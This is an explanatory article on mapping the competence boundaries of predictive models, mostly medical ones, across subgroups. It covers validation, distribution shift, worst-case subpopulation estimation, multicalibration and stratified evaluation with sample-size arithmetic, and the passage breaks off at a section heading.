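# Mapping where a model's competence ends across subpopulations before deployment

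## What it means to say where a model works

A predictive model, such as one that estimates from an ultrasound scan how likely a tumour is to be malignant, usually comes with a headline score that is an average over everyone in the test. Suppose a model gives the right answer for 90% of patients. It might be equally accurate across groups, or it might be right for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine tenths of the total and for only 45% of the rest, because 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90. If the question is a yes-or-no one, 45% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

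Evaluators try to find that tenth before the model goes into use, and to describe it well enough for a hospital to act on. Most of their methods come from medicine, where researchers have long tested risk scores on new patients. Developers of general-purpose AI systems now face the same problem, but theirs is harder because nobody fixes in advance who will use such a system or for what.

### Subpopulations, domains and boundaries

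A subpopulation, or subgroup, is a subset of the people or cases a model serves, defined by one or more attributes such as age, illness, hospital or language. Subgroups overlap, so each patient belongs to many.

Suppose the badly served tenth are the patients over 80, and the hospital requires at least 85% accuracy. The model then meets the standard for patients up to age 80 but not for older ones. Age 80 is its competence boundary, the limit of the region where the model meets the standard. The boundary exists whether or not anyone tests for it, and testing can only estimate where it is.

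Now suppose the developers' test included nobody over 65. The domain of validity is the set of populations, settings and tasks for which there is evidence that the model meets the standard, so here it stops at 65. Patients between 65 and 80 are inside the competence boundary but outside the domain of validity, because the model works for them but there is no evidence of that yet. Test results can also make a model seem to work for more people than it does. If the developers included the over-80s but published only the 90% average, a reader would see that it was above 85% and assume the model met the standard for everyone. The average supports a claim only about that mix of patients, in those proportions, not about any one group within it.

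The "intended use" on a product's label is separate from where the product works. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) ties the term to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the label, which their advertising or statements may reveal. A distributor who intends a different use from the manufacturer's has to supply new labeling to match, so the intended use can change while the product stays the same. A label reading "for adults" would truthfully state what the maker wants the model to do, but it would be no evidence of the model's accuracy in a patient of 82.

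### The measures

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, treats every kind of mistake alike, which doctors rarely do. The finer measures are easiest to follow in a real case. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a test of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test covered 894 women. Counting an estimate of 10% or more as "high risk" sorts them like this:

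| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Low risk | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the model put at high risk (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it put at low risk (296 of 460, or 64%). Positive predictive value is the share of women put at high risk who had cancer (414 of 578, or 72%). A woman who has just received a high-risk result needs the positive predictive value, because she does not know whether she has cancer.

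Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. Nearly half the women in this test had cancer. Take a clinic where only one tumour in ten is malignant, and keep sensitivity and specificity as they were. Out of 1,000 women the model would then produce about 95 correct alarms and 321 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop from 72% to 23%. (Keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed is itself quite an assumption. A clinic with fewer cancers may well see earlier and subtler ones.)

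These figures all depend on the 10% threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91. However, the AUROC measures only ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change its AUROC, but no woman would then have an estimate above 1%, and a surgeon using the 10% threshold would treat every tumour as low risk.

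Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, would reveal that error. It also revealed a real error in ADNEX, which ranked these women very well but underestimated their risk on average. The predicted probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but there were 434, or 23% more.

A model that is calibrated on average can still be miscalibrated for subgroups, because estimates that are too high for one group can cancel out estimates that are too low for another. The strictest form of calibration would require the probabilities to hold for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as unachievable in practice. Evaluators can instead check calibration separately in chosen groups, as they did for ADNEX by menopausal status. Such checks have found errors. In *Beyond AUC*, a review of prediction models in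 cancer care, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026) cite PREDICT, a breast cancer survival model whose estimates were inaccurate for young women whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes and who had received no systemic treatment, meaning drugs that act on the whole body.

### Internal and external validation

A model usually scores better on the data used to build it than on new data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed by how much, using data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They drew samples of different sizes, built a model on each to predict the risk of death, and scored it on the same patients. With small samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for a model built on all the patients.

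Internal validation corrects for a model's inflated score on the data used to build it, without needing data from another source. Developers can hold back some patients for testing, but Collins and colleagues prefer to rebuild the model hundreds of times on resampled data. They measure how much each version's performance drops when tested on the original data, then subtract the average drop from the original model's score. The result is a fair estimate of performance, but only for more patients of the same kind.

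External validation tests a finished model on people from a place, time or setting that did not supply its development data. The ADNEX figures above are an example, since the development data came from women recruited between 1999 and 2012 and the test data from women recruited between 2015 and 2019. The developers of ISARIC 4C, a British model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate, used an intermediate approach. They repeatedly built the model on data from eight UK regions and tested it on the ninth, and the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This is decent evidence that the model ranks patients about equally well across the UK. It is much weaker evidence about other countries, and AUROC does not measure calibration.

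Whether the test patients resemble the ones the model will be used on matters more than whether the test is external. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) argues that a careful internal validation may be enough if the development data are large and already represent the target population, and that an external test on a conveniently available but different population could be worth less. It also argues that calling a model "validated" is meaningless without naming the population, and that a new intended use calls for a new validation exercise, even if that only means thinking hard about whether the old results apply. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) goes further, arguing that no model is ever permanently validated, because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time.

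### Two ways for patients to differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data the model receives in use. Here, *x* is the information the model receives about a patient and *y* is the outcome. Covariate shift is a change in *p*(*x*), how often each kind of patient turns up, and outcome shift is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), how likely the outcome is for a patient of that kind.

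Covariate shift can occur when a model built at a specialist cancer centre is moved to a general hospital, where patients are older and their tumours less advanced. Patients with identical test results face the same risk at either hospital, but the mix of patients differs. This difference alone can greatly lower the model's average accuracy. In the opening example, if the over-80s rose from a tenth of patients to half, accuracy would fall from 90% to 70%, even though the model and its accuracy for any given patient had not changed.

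Surgery is one example of outcome shift. Collins and colleagues note that more patients now survive their operations because techniques have improved. A patient today has a lower risk of dying than someone of the same age with a heart in the same condition had twenty years ago. A model built on the older records will therefore overstate today's risk.

The two kinds of change call for different evidence. If the developers had broken down their old results by age, they could have calculated the fall to 70% in advance by changing the weights on the age groups. Reweighting old records would not reveal that surgeons have improved; someone has to look at recent outcomes or know about the change from another source. The two changes often occur together, and a new scanner or laboratory method can complicate matters further by giving the same patient a different *x*.

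### Where the idea comes from

In medicine the usual starting point is Justice, Covinsky and Berlin (1999), *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information*. They divided the generalizability of a prognostic system into reproducibility, which is accuracy in new patients from the same population, and transportability, which is accuracy in patients from a different but plausibly related one. A system might lose accuracy in another historical period, at another location, with a different spectrum of disease or over a longer follow-up. They judged a system only by its predictions, so their scheme applies as readily to a neural network as to the cancer staging systems they tried it on. On their account, evidence of generalizability builds up like support for a scientific hypothesis. The more numerous and varied the settings in which a system has proved accurate, the more likely it is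 to work in the next one. The scheme records where a system has worked but doesn't set a limit beyond which users should stop trusting its predictions.

Chemical regulators have asked for an explicit boundary on where a model works. Toxicologists use models called (Q)SARs to predict a property of a substance, such as whether it is toxic, from its chemical structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), agreed by its member countries, call for each model to have "a defined domain of applicability". The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) describes this as the range of structures and responses within which the model predicts "with a given reliability". Under the framework, assessors normally set aside a prediction for a substance outside the domain and treat one near the edge as more uncertain.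 The framework also notes that a narrower domain generally brings better performance. A developer can therefore improve a model's score by excluding chemicals that are hard to predict, so the score should always be read together with the domain.

Makers of automated vehicles speak of an operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines it as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", a definition taken from a 2018 engineering standard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses nearly the same words. Taken literally, this definition describes an intended use more than a domain of validity, and the EU's approval form accordingly has separate entries for the domain and for the manufacturer's verification and validation. In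 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. According to the law firm Sidley, the draft required manufacturers to describe the domain by geography, road type, speed limit, weather, lighting and other traffic. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that driving performance must at least match that of a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must back their systems with simulation, track tests and real-world trials.

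A car that reaches the edge of its domain can slow down or stop, and the EU regulation provides for such manoeuvres. But a hospital risk score that doesn't check whether a patient falls within its domain will return a number for a patient of 82 just as it does for a patient of 50.

### The parts of a boundary claim

A boundary statement is a written claim about for whom, where and for what uses a model meets a standard, with the evidence for that claim and its uncertainty. It needs eight parts before anyone can check it.

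- The population, in terms a user can apply to the person in front of them. "Adults aged 18 to 80" will do; "typical patients" will not.
- The setting: the kind of site, its equipment and the care around it, along with the mix of tasks and conditions the site brings (engineers call this its operational profile).
- The task, including the time horizon. Good predictions of survival at one year do not establish good predictions at two.
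- The measure, and the decision threshold if the measure depends on one.
- The acceptable level. Statistics cannot supply this. Using ADNEX at a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, and clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. The claim should also say whether the level applies to the average, to each named subgroup, or to the worst-served group above a certain size, whose average loss theorists call worst-case subpopulation performance.
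- The evidence: internal or external, how many people, from where, and how they differ from the population in the claim. Sperrin and colleagues call that difference the validation gap.
- The uncertainty, given separately for each subgroup. With 1,000 test patients, the 90% average in the opening example has a margin of about two percentage points either way. The 45% for the over-80s rests on 100 patients, and its margin is about ten.
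- The date, of the data as well as of the claim. A statement issued this year on the strength of ten-year-old surgical records describes the surgery of ten years ago.

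## What theory allows one to conclude from subgroup results

Testing a model on a list of chosen groups can miss the patients it serves badly, because they may share a combination of attributes that nobody thought to include. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a common blood thinner. The model's errors varied significantly across groups defined by age and race together, which looking at age or race alone did not reveal. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, and a test on 1,000 patients would average about one patient per combination.

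Li and colleagues ask how high the average error could be in any group that makes up at least a given share of the data, so they don't need a list of subgroups.

### The worst case for a group of a given size

The evaluator first picks the attributes that may define a group, written *Z*. These could be age and postcode, or everything in the medical record. Each combination of attributes has a conditional risk, *μ*(*Z*), which is the model's average loss on people with those attributes. (Loss can be any measure of error. Here it is the share of wrong answers.) A subpopulation *Q* has a share of at least *α* if the distribution of the data, *P*, splits into *Q* and some remainder *Q′* like this:

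*P* = *aQ* + (1 − *a*)*Q′*, with *a* ≥ *α*

The worst-case subpopulation performance is the highest average of *μ*(*Z*) over every such *Q*. Ranking people by conditional risk and averaging over the top *α* gives this value without searching through the infinitely many possible splits. Finance uses the same tail average, called conditional value at risk, to measure how bad an investment's worst outcomes are.

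Suppose the test data fall into ten strata of equal size, with error rates of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 20 and 45%. The mean is 10%. The worst fifth consists of the last two strata and averages 32.5%. Larger shares take in better-served patients, so the worst case falls:

| Share of the data (*α*) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 45% | 32.5% | 25% | 20.3% | 17.2% | 15% | 13.3% | 10% |

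If the hospital tolerates an error rate of 15%, the smallest share for which the worst case stays acceptable is 60%. Li and colleagues call this threshold *α\** and treat it as a certificate of robustness, with lower values being better.

The 60% figure means that any group containing at least 60% of the data has an *average* error of at most 15%, and that some smaller groups have a higher average. Because the bound applies to the average, a large enough group can still include people the model serves poorly, and the worst 60% includes the stratum with 45% errors. The figure does not mean that the model fails 60% of patients, since eight of the ten strata have error rates of 10% or less.

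*W*(*α*), the worst-case error for share *α*, is also the highest average error the model could have at any hospital where no kind of patient is more than 1/*α* times as common as in the test data. For the model that was right for 95% of other patients but only 45% of the over-80s, who made up a tenth of the test data, the worst fifth would be half over-80s, with 55% errors, and half other patients, with 5%, which averages 30%. The model would have the same error rate at a hospital where over-80s were five times as common, making up half of all patients. This equivalence holds only if the error rate for each kind of patient stays the same at the new hospital, so it can fail under outcome shift.

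The evaluator still has to choose *α*. Li and colleagues suggest using the size of a group the evaluator is already worried about. In the warfarin data, the least represented racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5%, and setting *α* at 5% would protect every other group of that size. Jeong and Namkoong (2020) developed a similar method for treatment effects in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*. They recommend a smaller *α* when the study population is unrepresentative, and they also suggest computing the worst case over a range of shares so that the evaluator doesn't have to defend any single one.

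### Estimating the worst case

The example with ten strata assumes that the error rate in each is known. With real data it rarely is, because hardly any two patients have the same combination of age, weight, kidney function and other characteristics. The evaluator can see whether the model was wrong about a particular patient, but not how often it is wrong about patients like that one. Ranking patients by their own errors would be useless, because in a test with 10% errors, the worst tenth would be the patients the model got wrong, and their error rate would be 100%.

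Li and colleagues therefore estimate in two stages. They set aside part of the test data and use the rest to train an auxiliary model that predicts the main model's loss from *Z*. They then rank the set-aside patients by predicted loss and average over the top *α*. To use all the data, they rotate which part they set aside and average the results. Every patient in the test data needs a recorded outcome, since estimating performance without outcomes requires other methods.

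Without further correction, the estimate would be biased, because machine-learning models tend to pull extreme predictions towards the middle, and the extremes matter here. If the auxiliary model ranked the ten strata correctly but moved each prediction halfway towards the mean of 10%, it would predict 27.5% for the worst stratum and 15% for the next. The worst fifth would then appear to average 21.25% instead of 32.5%.

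The remedy, which statisticians call debiasing, is to compare the predictions for the selected patients with their actual outcomes and add the average difference to the estimate. Here the difference is 11.25 points, which brings the estimate back to 32.5%. When the selected patients make up exactly the share *α*, the predictions cancel out, and the estimate is the observed error rate among patients whom the auxiliary model, trained on other patients, identified as the worst served. The auxiliary model therefore only has to find the right patients. Its mistakes about who belongs in the group mostly concern patients near the cut-off, whose risks are similar, so they have little effect on the estimate. Li and colleagues prove that the error of the corrected estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, even if the auxiliary model's error shrinks more slowly, at about the cube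 root.

They compute *α\**, however, from the uncorrected predictions. With the flattened predictions above, *α\** would be about 0.41 instead of 0.6, making the model look considerably more robust than it is. The discrepancy would shrink as the auxiliary model improved, but an evaluator with a modest test set should probably trust the corrected curve more than the certificate.

High estimates from this method are more reliable than low ones. If the auxiliary model picks the wrong patients, their true error rate cannot exceed the worst case, which is by definition the highest rate for any group of that size. Apart from sampling error, a high estimate therefore indicates a real problem, while a low one may mean that the auxiliary model picked the wrong patients. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proves a result of this kind for the people a policy harms most. Even a badly wrong model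 of who they are gives a valid limit on one side.

Sampling error also grows as the group gets smaller. In a test on 1,000 patients, the worst fifth contains 200, so its 32.5% error rate has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. For the worst twentieth, with 50 patients and an error rate of 45%, the margin is nearly 14 points.

### A dispute over the correction

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) presented a similar estimator at about the same time. Li and colleagues say that it is not debiased and that its proof contains errors. The disagreement is about the cut-off, the predicted risk above which a patient counts as one of the worst served. Li and colleagues find the cut-off as part of the final calculation, while Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate it beforehand from separate data and plug it in. Li and colleagues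 object that an error in the cut-off would then need its own correction.

It appears not to. When the group may depend on any of the chosen attributes, the estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues simplifies to

cut-off + (1/*α*) × average of (loss − cut-off) over selected patients, counting everyone else as zero.

In the ten strata, with *α* at 0.2, any cut-off between 10% and 20% is right. A cut-off of 12% gives 12 + 20.5, and a cut-off of 18% gives 18 + 14.5. Both total 32.5%, because raising the cut-off within this range adds to one term what it takes from the other. A cut-off of 8%, which wrongly includes a third stratum, gives 33.5%, only one percentage point too high. In smoother data the changes don't cancel exactly, but the error in the result is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the cut-off.

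Kallus also estimates the cut-off separately and proves that the result is robust to errors in it. Kallus's formula has the same form as the one above if the terms that deal with who received the treatment are removed. Li and colleagues raise a fair objection to the written proof, which cites a theorem on optimization although the formula in question doesn't optimize anything. But Subbaswamy and colleagues seem to be right that the estimator corrects for its own first-order errors, which is what matters to a user.

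Unlike the other, their version also lets the evaluator hold some attributes fixed while others vary, for example keeping the patients the same while doctors' habits change. Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this with one hospital's data on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They held demographics and disease status fixed and looked for the patterns of ordering a particular lab test under which the model did worst. Doctors at the hospital ordered the test for 11% of emergency patients, but in the worst 39% of the data the rate was 23%.

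A second hospital in the same network had similar patients and an ordering rate of 23%, so the researchers could check the prediction there. The model's accuracy was lower than at the first hospital and roughly equal to the estimated worst case, well within the 95% confidence interval. This is only one comparison between two related hospitals, chosen because their ordering rates differed. Still, the first hospital's data alone had been enough to predict which change would lower the model's accuracy and by about how much. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, later used the worst-performing subset as the starting point for AFISP, a method that searches for describable subgroups on which a model performs poorly.

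### Warfarin doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues tested their method on two problems, one of which was predicting warfarin doses. The data covered 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. On average, a simple linear model had predicted those doses as well as more complicated models. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the linear model did worse on small groups, so they let *Z* include every recorded feature and compared four kinds of model. The linear model did about as well as the others even for the worst 5% of patients, which is a good reason to prefer it. But all four did badly on those patients, with losses up to six times the average.

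On the satellite problem, Li and colleagues tested whether worst-case estimates predict how models perform on later data. The task was to sort images into 62 categories of building and land use. They took four models with almost the same accuracy (59% to 61%) on images from before 2014 and estimated each model's worst case on those images. CLIP WiSE-FT, which builds on a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, had by far the best worst case, although another model had a better average loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT scored 56%, against 51% to 53% for the others, and on those from Africa, the hardest region, it scored 38%, against 31% to 33%.

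Choosing by the worst-case estimate gave the right model, while choosing by average loss would have given the one with the lowest later accuracy. This evidence is limited to four models and one dataset, and earlier work had already given reasons to expect CLIP to be robust. The selected model's accuracy was also 23 points lower on the new African images than its old average. The method was useful for choosing between models, but a user in Africa would still have needed to know that even the best one was wrong more than half the time.

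### What the worst case leaves out

The guarantee covers only groups that the attributes in *Z* can define. Suppose half the patients in the stratum with 20% errors speak a language that the hospital does not record. If the model is wrong about 40% of them and none of the others, the true worst fifth has an error rate of 35%, but an evaluator without the language data would still report 32.5%. Adding attributes can raise the true worst case but never lower it. It also makes estimation harder, because the auxiliary model has more to learn from the same number of patients.

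It also covers only mixtures of people already in the data, because reweighting can make a rare kind of patient more common but cannot add a kind that was never tested. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model tested in an emergency department. Reweighting those patients cannot show how the model would do in intensive care, where things happen that cannot happen in an emergency department. Jeong and Namkoong say that the method gives a meaningful assurance only if the study includes varied subpopulations, though it can still reveal a problem when the study is unrepresentative. Many medical studies lack this variety. Across more than 10,000 cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute, fewer than 5% of participants were non-white.

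Evaluators could infer little from a small *α\** about the people missing from such data. In a boundary statement, the population must be the one the evaluators sampled, and *Z* must appear next to the number.

### Why the best possible model still performs unequally

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor, one that returns the true probability of the outcome given its inputs, usually performs unequally across groups. So when a model does worse for one group than another, it is often a mistake to blame the model, even if the data are representative and the estimates precise.

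Suppose a model can tell low-risk patients, who have a 5% chance of the disease, from high-risk patients, who have a 40% chance. The best yes-or-no answer is "no" for both, and it will be wrong for 5% of low-risk patients and 40% of high-risk patients. If nine tenths of group A are low-risk, the lowest achievable error rate for the group is 8.5%. If only half of group B are low-risk, it is 22.5%. The gap is 14 points, and no model with the same inputs could reduce either error rate.

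If the hospital's limit is 15%, group B is outside the competence boundary whatever the reason, but the reason affects what to do about it. More training data from group B would not help here, while a new blood test that separated sick from healthy high-risk patients might help a great deal.

How groups differ determines which measures *should* agree between them. Pfohl and colleagues describe the possible differences with causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows show what influences what. The inputs may help cause the outcome, as smoking and blood pressure help cause heart disease, or the outcome may cause the inputs, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray. Four simple cases follow, and real data may combine them.

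| How the groups differ | What the best predictor should have in common across groups |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift: a different mix of patients, but the same risk for the same inputs | Calibration, and performance among patients with the same inputs |
| Outcome shift: a different risk for the same inputs | Calibration, if the model knows the group |
| Label shift: the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Sensitivity and specificity if the model does not know the group; calibration if it does |
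| Presentation shift: the disease is equally common but looks different | Calibration, if the model knows the group |

Under label shift, a test can have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two groups but different positive predictive values. If 20% of one group and 2% of the other have the disease, the positive predictive values are 67% and 14%. An evaluator could therefore correctly report either no difference between the groups or a large one, depending on whether they compared sensitivities or positive predictive values. Telling the model which group a patient belongs to would let it lower its estimates for the lower-prevalence group and make them calibrated, but fewer of that group's real cases would then cross a fixed threshold, so the sensitivities would no longer match.

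### When the data mislead

All of this assumes that the test data represent the people the model will serve. Selection bias can make the comparison between groups invalid, and it may not be detectable from the data. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups have a disease. The records include everyone in the first group. In the second, they include everyone with the disease but only half of those without it, because the rest don't visit the hospital. Of every 100 people in the second group, the records would contain 10 with the disease and 45 without, so the disease would seem to affect 18%. A model fitted to these records would look well calibrated for both groups but overstate the second group's risk by about 80%.

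Pfohl and colleagues work out when such a model can be trusted. If a person's chance of entering the data depends only on the model's inputs or only on the group, the best predictor for each group carries over to the full population. If that chance depends on the outcome together with the inputs or the group, as in this example, the predictor does not carry over. Evaluators need to know how people entered the data to tell which case applies, because they can't determine this from the records alone.

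### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation for gaps that come from a different mix of patients. The evaluator chooses a control variable, which may be the inputs, the outcome or the predicted risk, and reweights the whole test population so that this variable is distributed as it is in the group of interest. The evaluator then subtracts the reweighted performance from the group's own. In the example with two kinds of patient, reweighting the test population to be half low-risk and half high-risk would give an error rate of 22.5%, the same as group B's, so the different mix explains the whole gap.

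The comparison also tests conditional independence, that is, whether group membership carries any further information once the control variable is fixed. For the best predictor without access to the group, a gap that remains after controlling for the inputs is evidence that patients with identical inputs face different risks in different groups. A gap that remains after controlling for the predicted risk is evidence of miscalibration.

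Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. The inputs accounted for much of the difference in performance between groups when the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted whether someone had public health insurance. For insurance, telling the model each person's group also improved its predictions for nearly every group. The insurance results suggest that the inputs lacked something relevant.

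However, a model can be at fault even when the difference is zero. Suppose a bad model answers "yes" for every high-risk patient and so gets 60% of them wrong, when 40% was achievable. Group B's error rate rises to 32.5%. The model makes the same mistake about high-risk patients across the whole population, so the reweighted population also has an error rate of 32.5% and the difference is still zero. The method can therefore explain away a gap that better training would have narrowed. It also fails when the inputs almost reveal the group, because reweighting the population then just selects the group itself, which leaves nothing to compare. Choosing the control variable requires some knowledge of the causes at work, although the tests can help to check a guess.

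### Calibration built in by training

The methods described so far test a finished model. In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, which builds a guarantee for many groups into the model itself. The developer specifies a large collection of overlapping groups, such as every group that a short rule about the inputs can define. Within each group, the predicted probabilities must match the observed frequencies to within a small tolerance. If women over 60 with diabetes are one of the groups, about 20% of those given a 20% risk should have the outcome. Multicalibration is stricter than calibration on average but less strict than calibration for every possible combination of characteristics.

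The training procedure looks for a group whose predictions are wrong on average and shifts them by the average error. Suppose a model gives everyone a risk of 20%, but the true risk is 30% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers, and each group makes up half the population. The model is calibrated on average, but not for either group. The procedure raises the smokers' predictions by 10 points, lowers the non-smokers' by 10 points, and then looks for errors by age, sex and so on. A later correction may bring back an error in a group already corrected, so the procedure has to keep checking. It must eventually stop, because shifting the predictions for a share *s* of people by their average error *d* lowers the mean squared error by *s* × *d*² (0.005 for the smokers), and squared error cannot fall below zero.

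Multicalibration fits well with the results of Pfohl and colleagues. When the data are free of selection bias, the best predictor that takes group membership as an input is calibrated within every group, so training for calibration moves a model towards a property of that predictor. Forcing sensitivity to be equal across groups would often move the model away from the best predictor.

The guarantee has limits similar to those of the worst-case method. It covers only groups in the specified collection that are large enough to measure, in data like the training data. It can fail at a new hospital where the same inputs carry a different risk. When the collection is rich, finding the group in which the predictions are off can also be computationally hard.

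Calibration also does not make a model accurate. Suppose 45% of the patients in the worst of the ten strata have the disease, and the model gives each of them a probability of 45%. The model is perfectly calibrated for that stratum, but a doctor who reads anything below 50% as "no disease" will be wrong about 45% of those patients.

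## Test results broken down by chosen subgroups

A hospital considering a model usually has particular patients in mind, such as the over-80s or people scanned on an older machine. The most direct check is to score the model on each group separately, which is called stratified or disaggregated evaluation. The evaluator names the groups in advance, splits the test data between them and computes the same measures for each. The calculation is easy, but the groups that cause the most worry are often the smallest in the data, and in a small group chance alone can make a model look better or worse than it is.

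### Choosing the groups

Most evaluators start with age, sex and race, but performance can also vary with equipment. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's cancer-detection system on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. The system did about equally well on machines from three manufacturers. Within one manufacturer's range, however, it recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine model for further checks, against 6.3% on an older one, a difference that stratifying by manufacturer alone would have missed.

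The evaluator also has to decide what the breakdown is for. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues separate confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated beforehand, from exploratory ones, which look for disparities worth testing later. They regard most of the well-known examples as exploratory, because confirmatory ones are so hard to design. If an evaluator tries thirty groups and picks out the one with the worst score, the model probably performs better on that group than the score indicates, and the result needs checking on new data before it goes into a boundary statement.

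### How many people each group needs

When a model is right for a share *p* of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that is right 90% of the time, this gives:

| People in the group | 25 | 50 | 100 | 385 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (percentage points) | ±12 | ±8 | ±6 | ±3 | ±2 |

A perfect score also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. A model that fails 3% of the time would still pass all 100 cases in a test with a probability of about 4.8% (0.97^100). No failures in 100 cases is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and no failures in *n* cases with a rate of up to about 3/*n*.

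Only the people a measure applies to count towards *n*. Sensitivity, for example, depends only on people who have the disease. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers 24,427 screening mammograms, of which 2,647 came from women with previous breast surgery. About 8 in 1,000 of those women had cancer, or about 21 cancers. If the tool found 90% of them, the margin of error for its sensitivity would be 13 percentage points. Reducing that to 3 points would require 385 cancers, and so about 48,000 women with previous breast surgery.

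Random sampling is an inefficient way to find members of a rare group. If a group makes up 2% of patients, an evaluator needs about 19,000 patients to get 385 of its members. Evaluators usually address this by oversampling small groups, then weighting them back down when computing the overall average. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, call for datasets enriched this way. They tested the Google system on 45,602 women, and 25 of their 29 subgroups still had fewer than 300 positive cases. They could not divide the ethnic groups any further.

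Combining attributes shrinks the groups quickly. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew a test set of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. Splitting it by age, gender and race or ethnicity gave 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. The set contained 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. If the model were right about all six, its error rate for Hispanic women over 80 could still be 39%.

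Herlihy and colleagues also used data from an earlier study of speech recognition, which had 4,282 audio snippets but only 105 speakers. The snippets were not independent, since a system that mistranscribes one snippet because of the speaker's accent will probably mistranscribe that speaker's other snippets too. When the researchers treated the snippets as independent, they found that race and gender interacted, meaning that the error rate for a combination such as Black men was higher than adding the separate effects of race and gender would predict. When they averaged each speaker's snippets first, the evidence for an interaction disappeared, although the separate effects remained.

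### Measures and intervals

Accuracy, like positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is, so it is a poor measure for comparing groups. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% in every group, a test would be right for 94.7% of people in a group where 2% are ill and for 90.5% where 30% are ill. In their paper on *meval*, a software toolbox for stratified tests, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found that a skin lesion classifier's accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some, while its AUROC did not differ significantly. They also warn against the most popular calibration measure, the expected calibration error. Observed frequencies vary more by chance in smaller groups, so even a perfectly calibrated model looks worse calibrated there.

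The simple margin formula is unreliable in small groups. With six right answers out of six, it gives a margin of zero. For the same result, the Wilson interval, which the toolbox uses for accuracy, sensitivity and similar shares, runs from 61% to 100%. For 45 right out of 50, it runs from 79% to 96%, extending further below the observed 90% than above it. The simple approximation becomes more accurate as groups get larger. In simulations for *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), intervals of this type that were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 91.4% of the time in groups of 10 and 95.6% in groups of 200.

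A comparison between two subgroups should rest on the interval around the difference in their scores. *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, a study of a model that distinguishes two kinds of heart failure, reports an AUROC of 0.74 (interval 0.60 to 0.87) for Black patients and 0.61 (0.54 to 0.68) for White patients, and calls this a race-associated disparity. These intervals imply that the difference could be anywhere from about 0.03 in favour of White patients to 0.28 in favour of Black patients, which is too wide a range to tell which group the model serves better.

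### Many groups, many chances to be wrong

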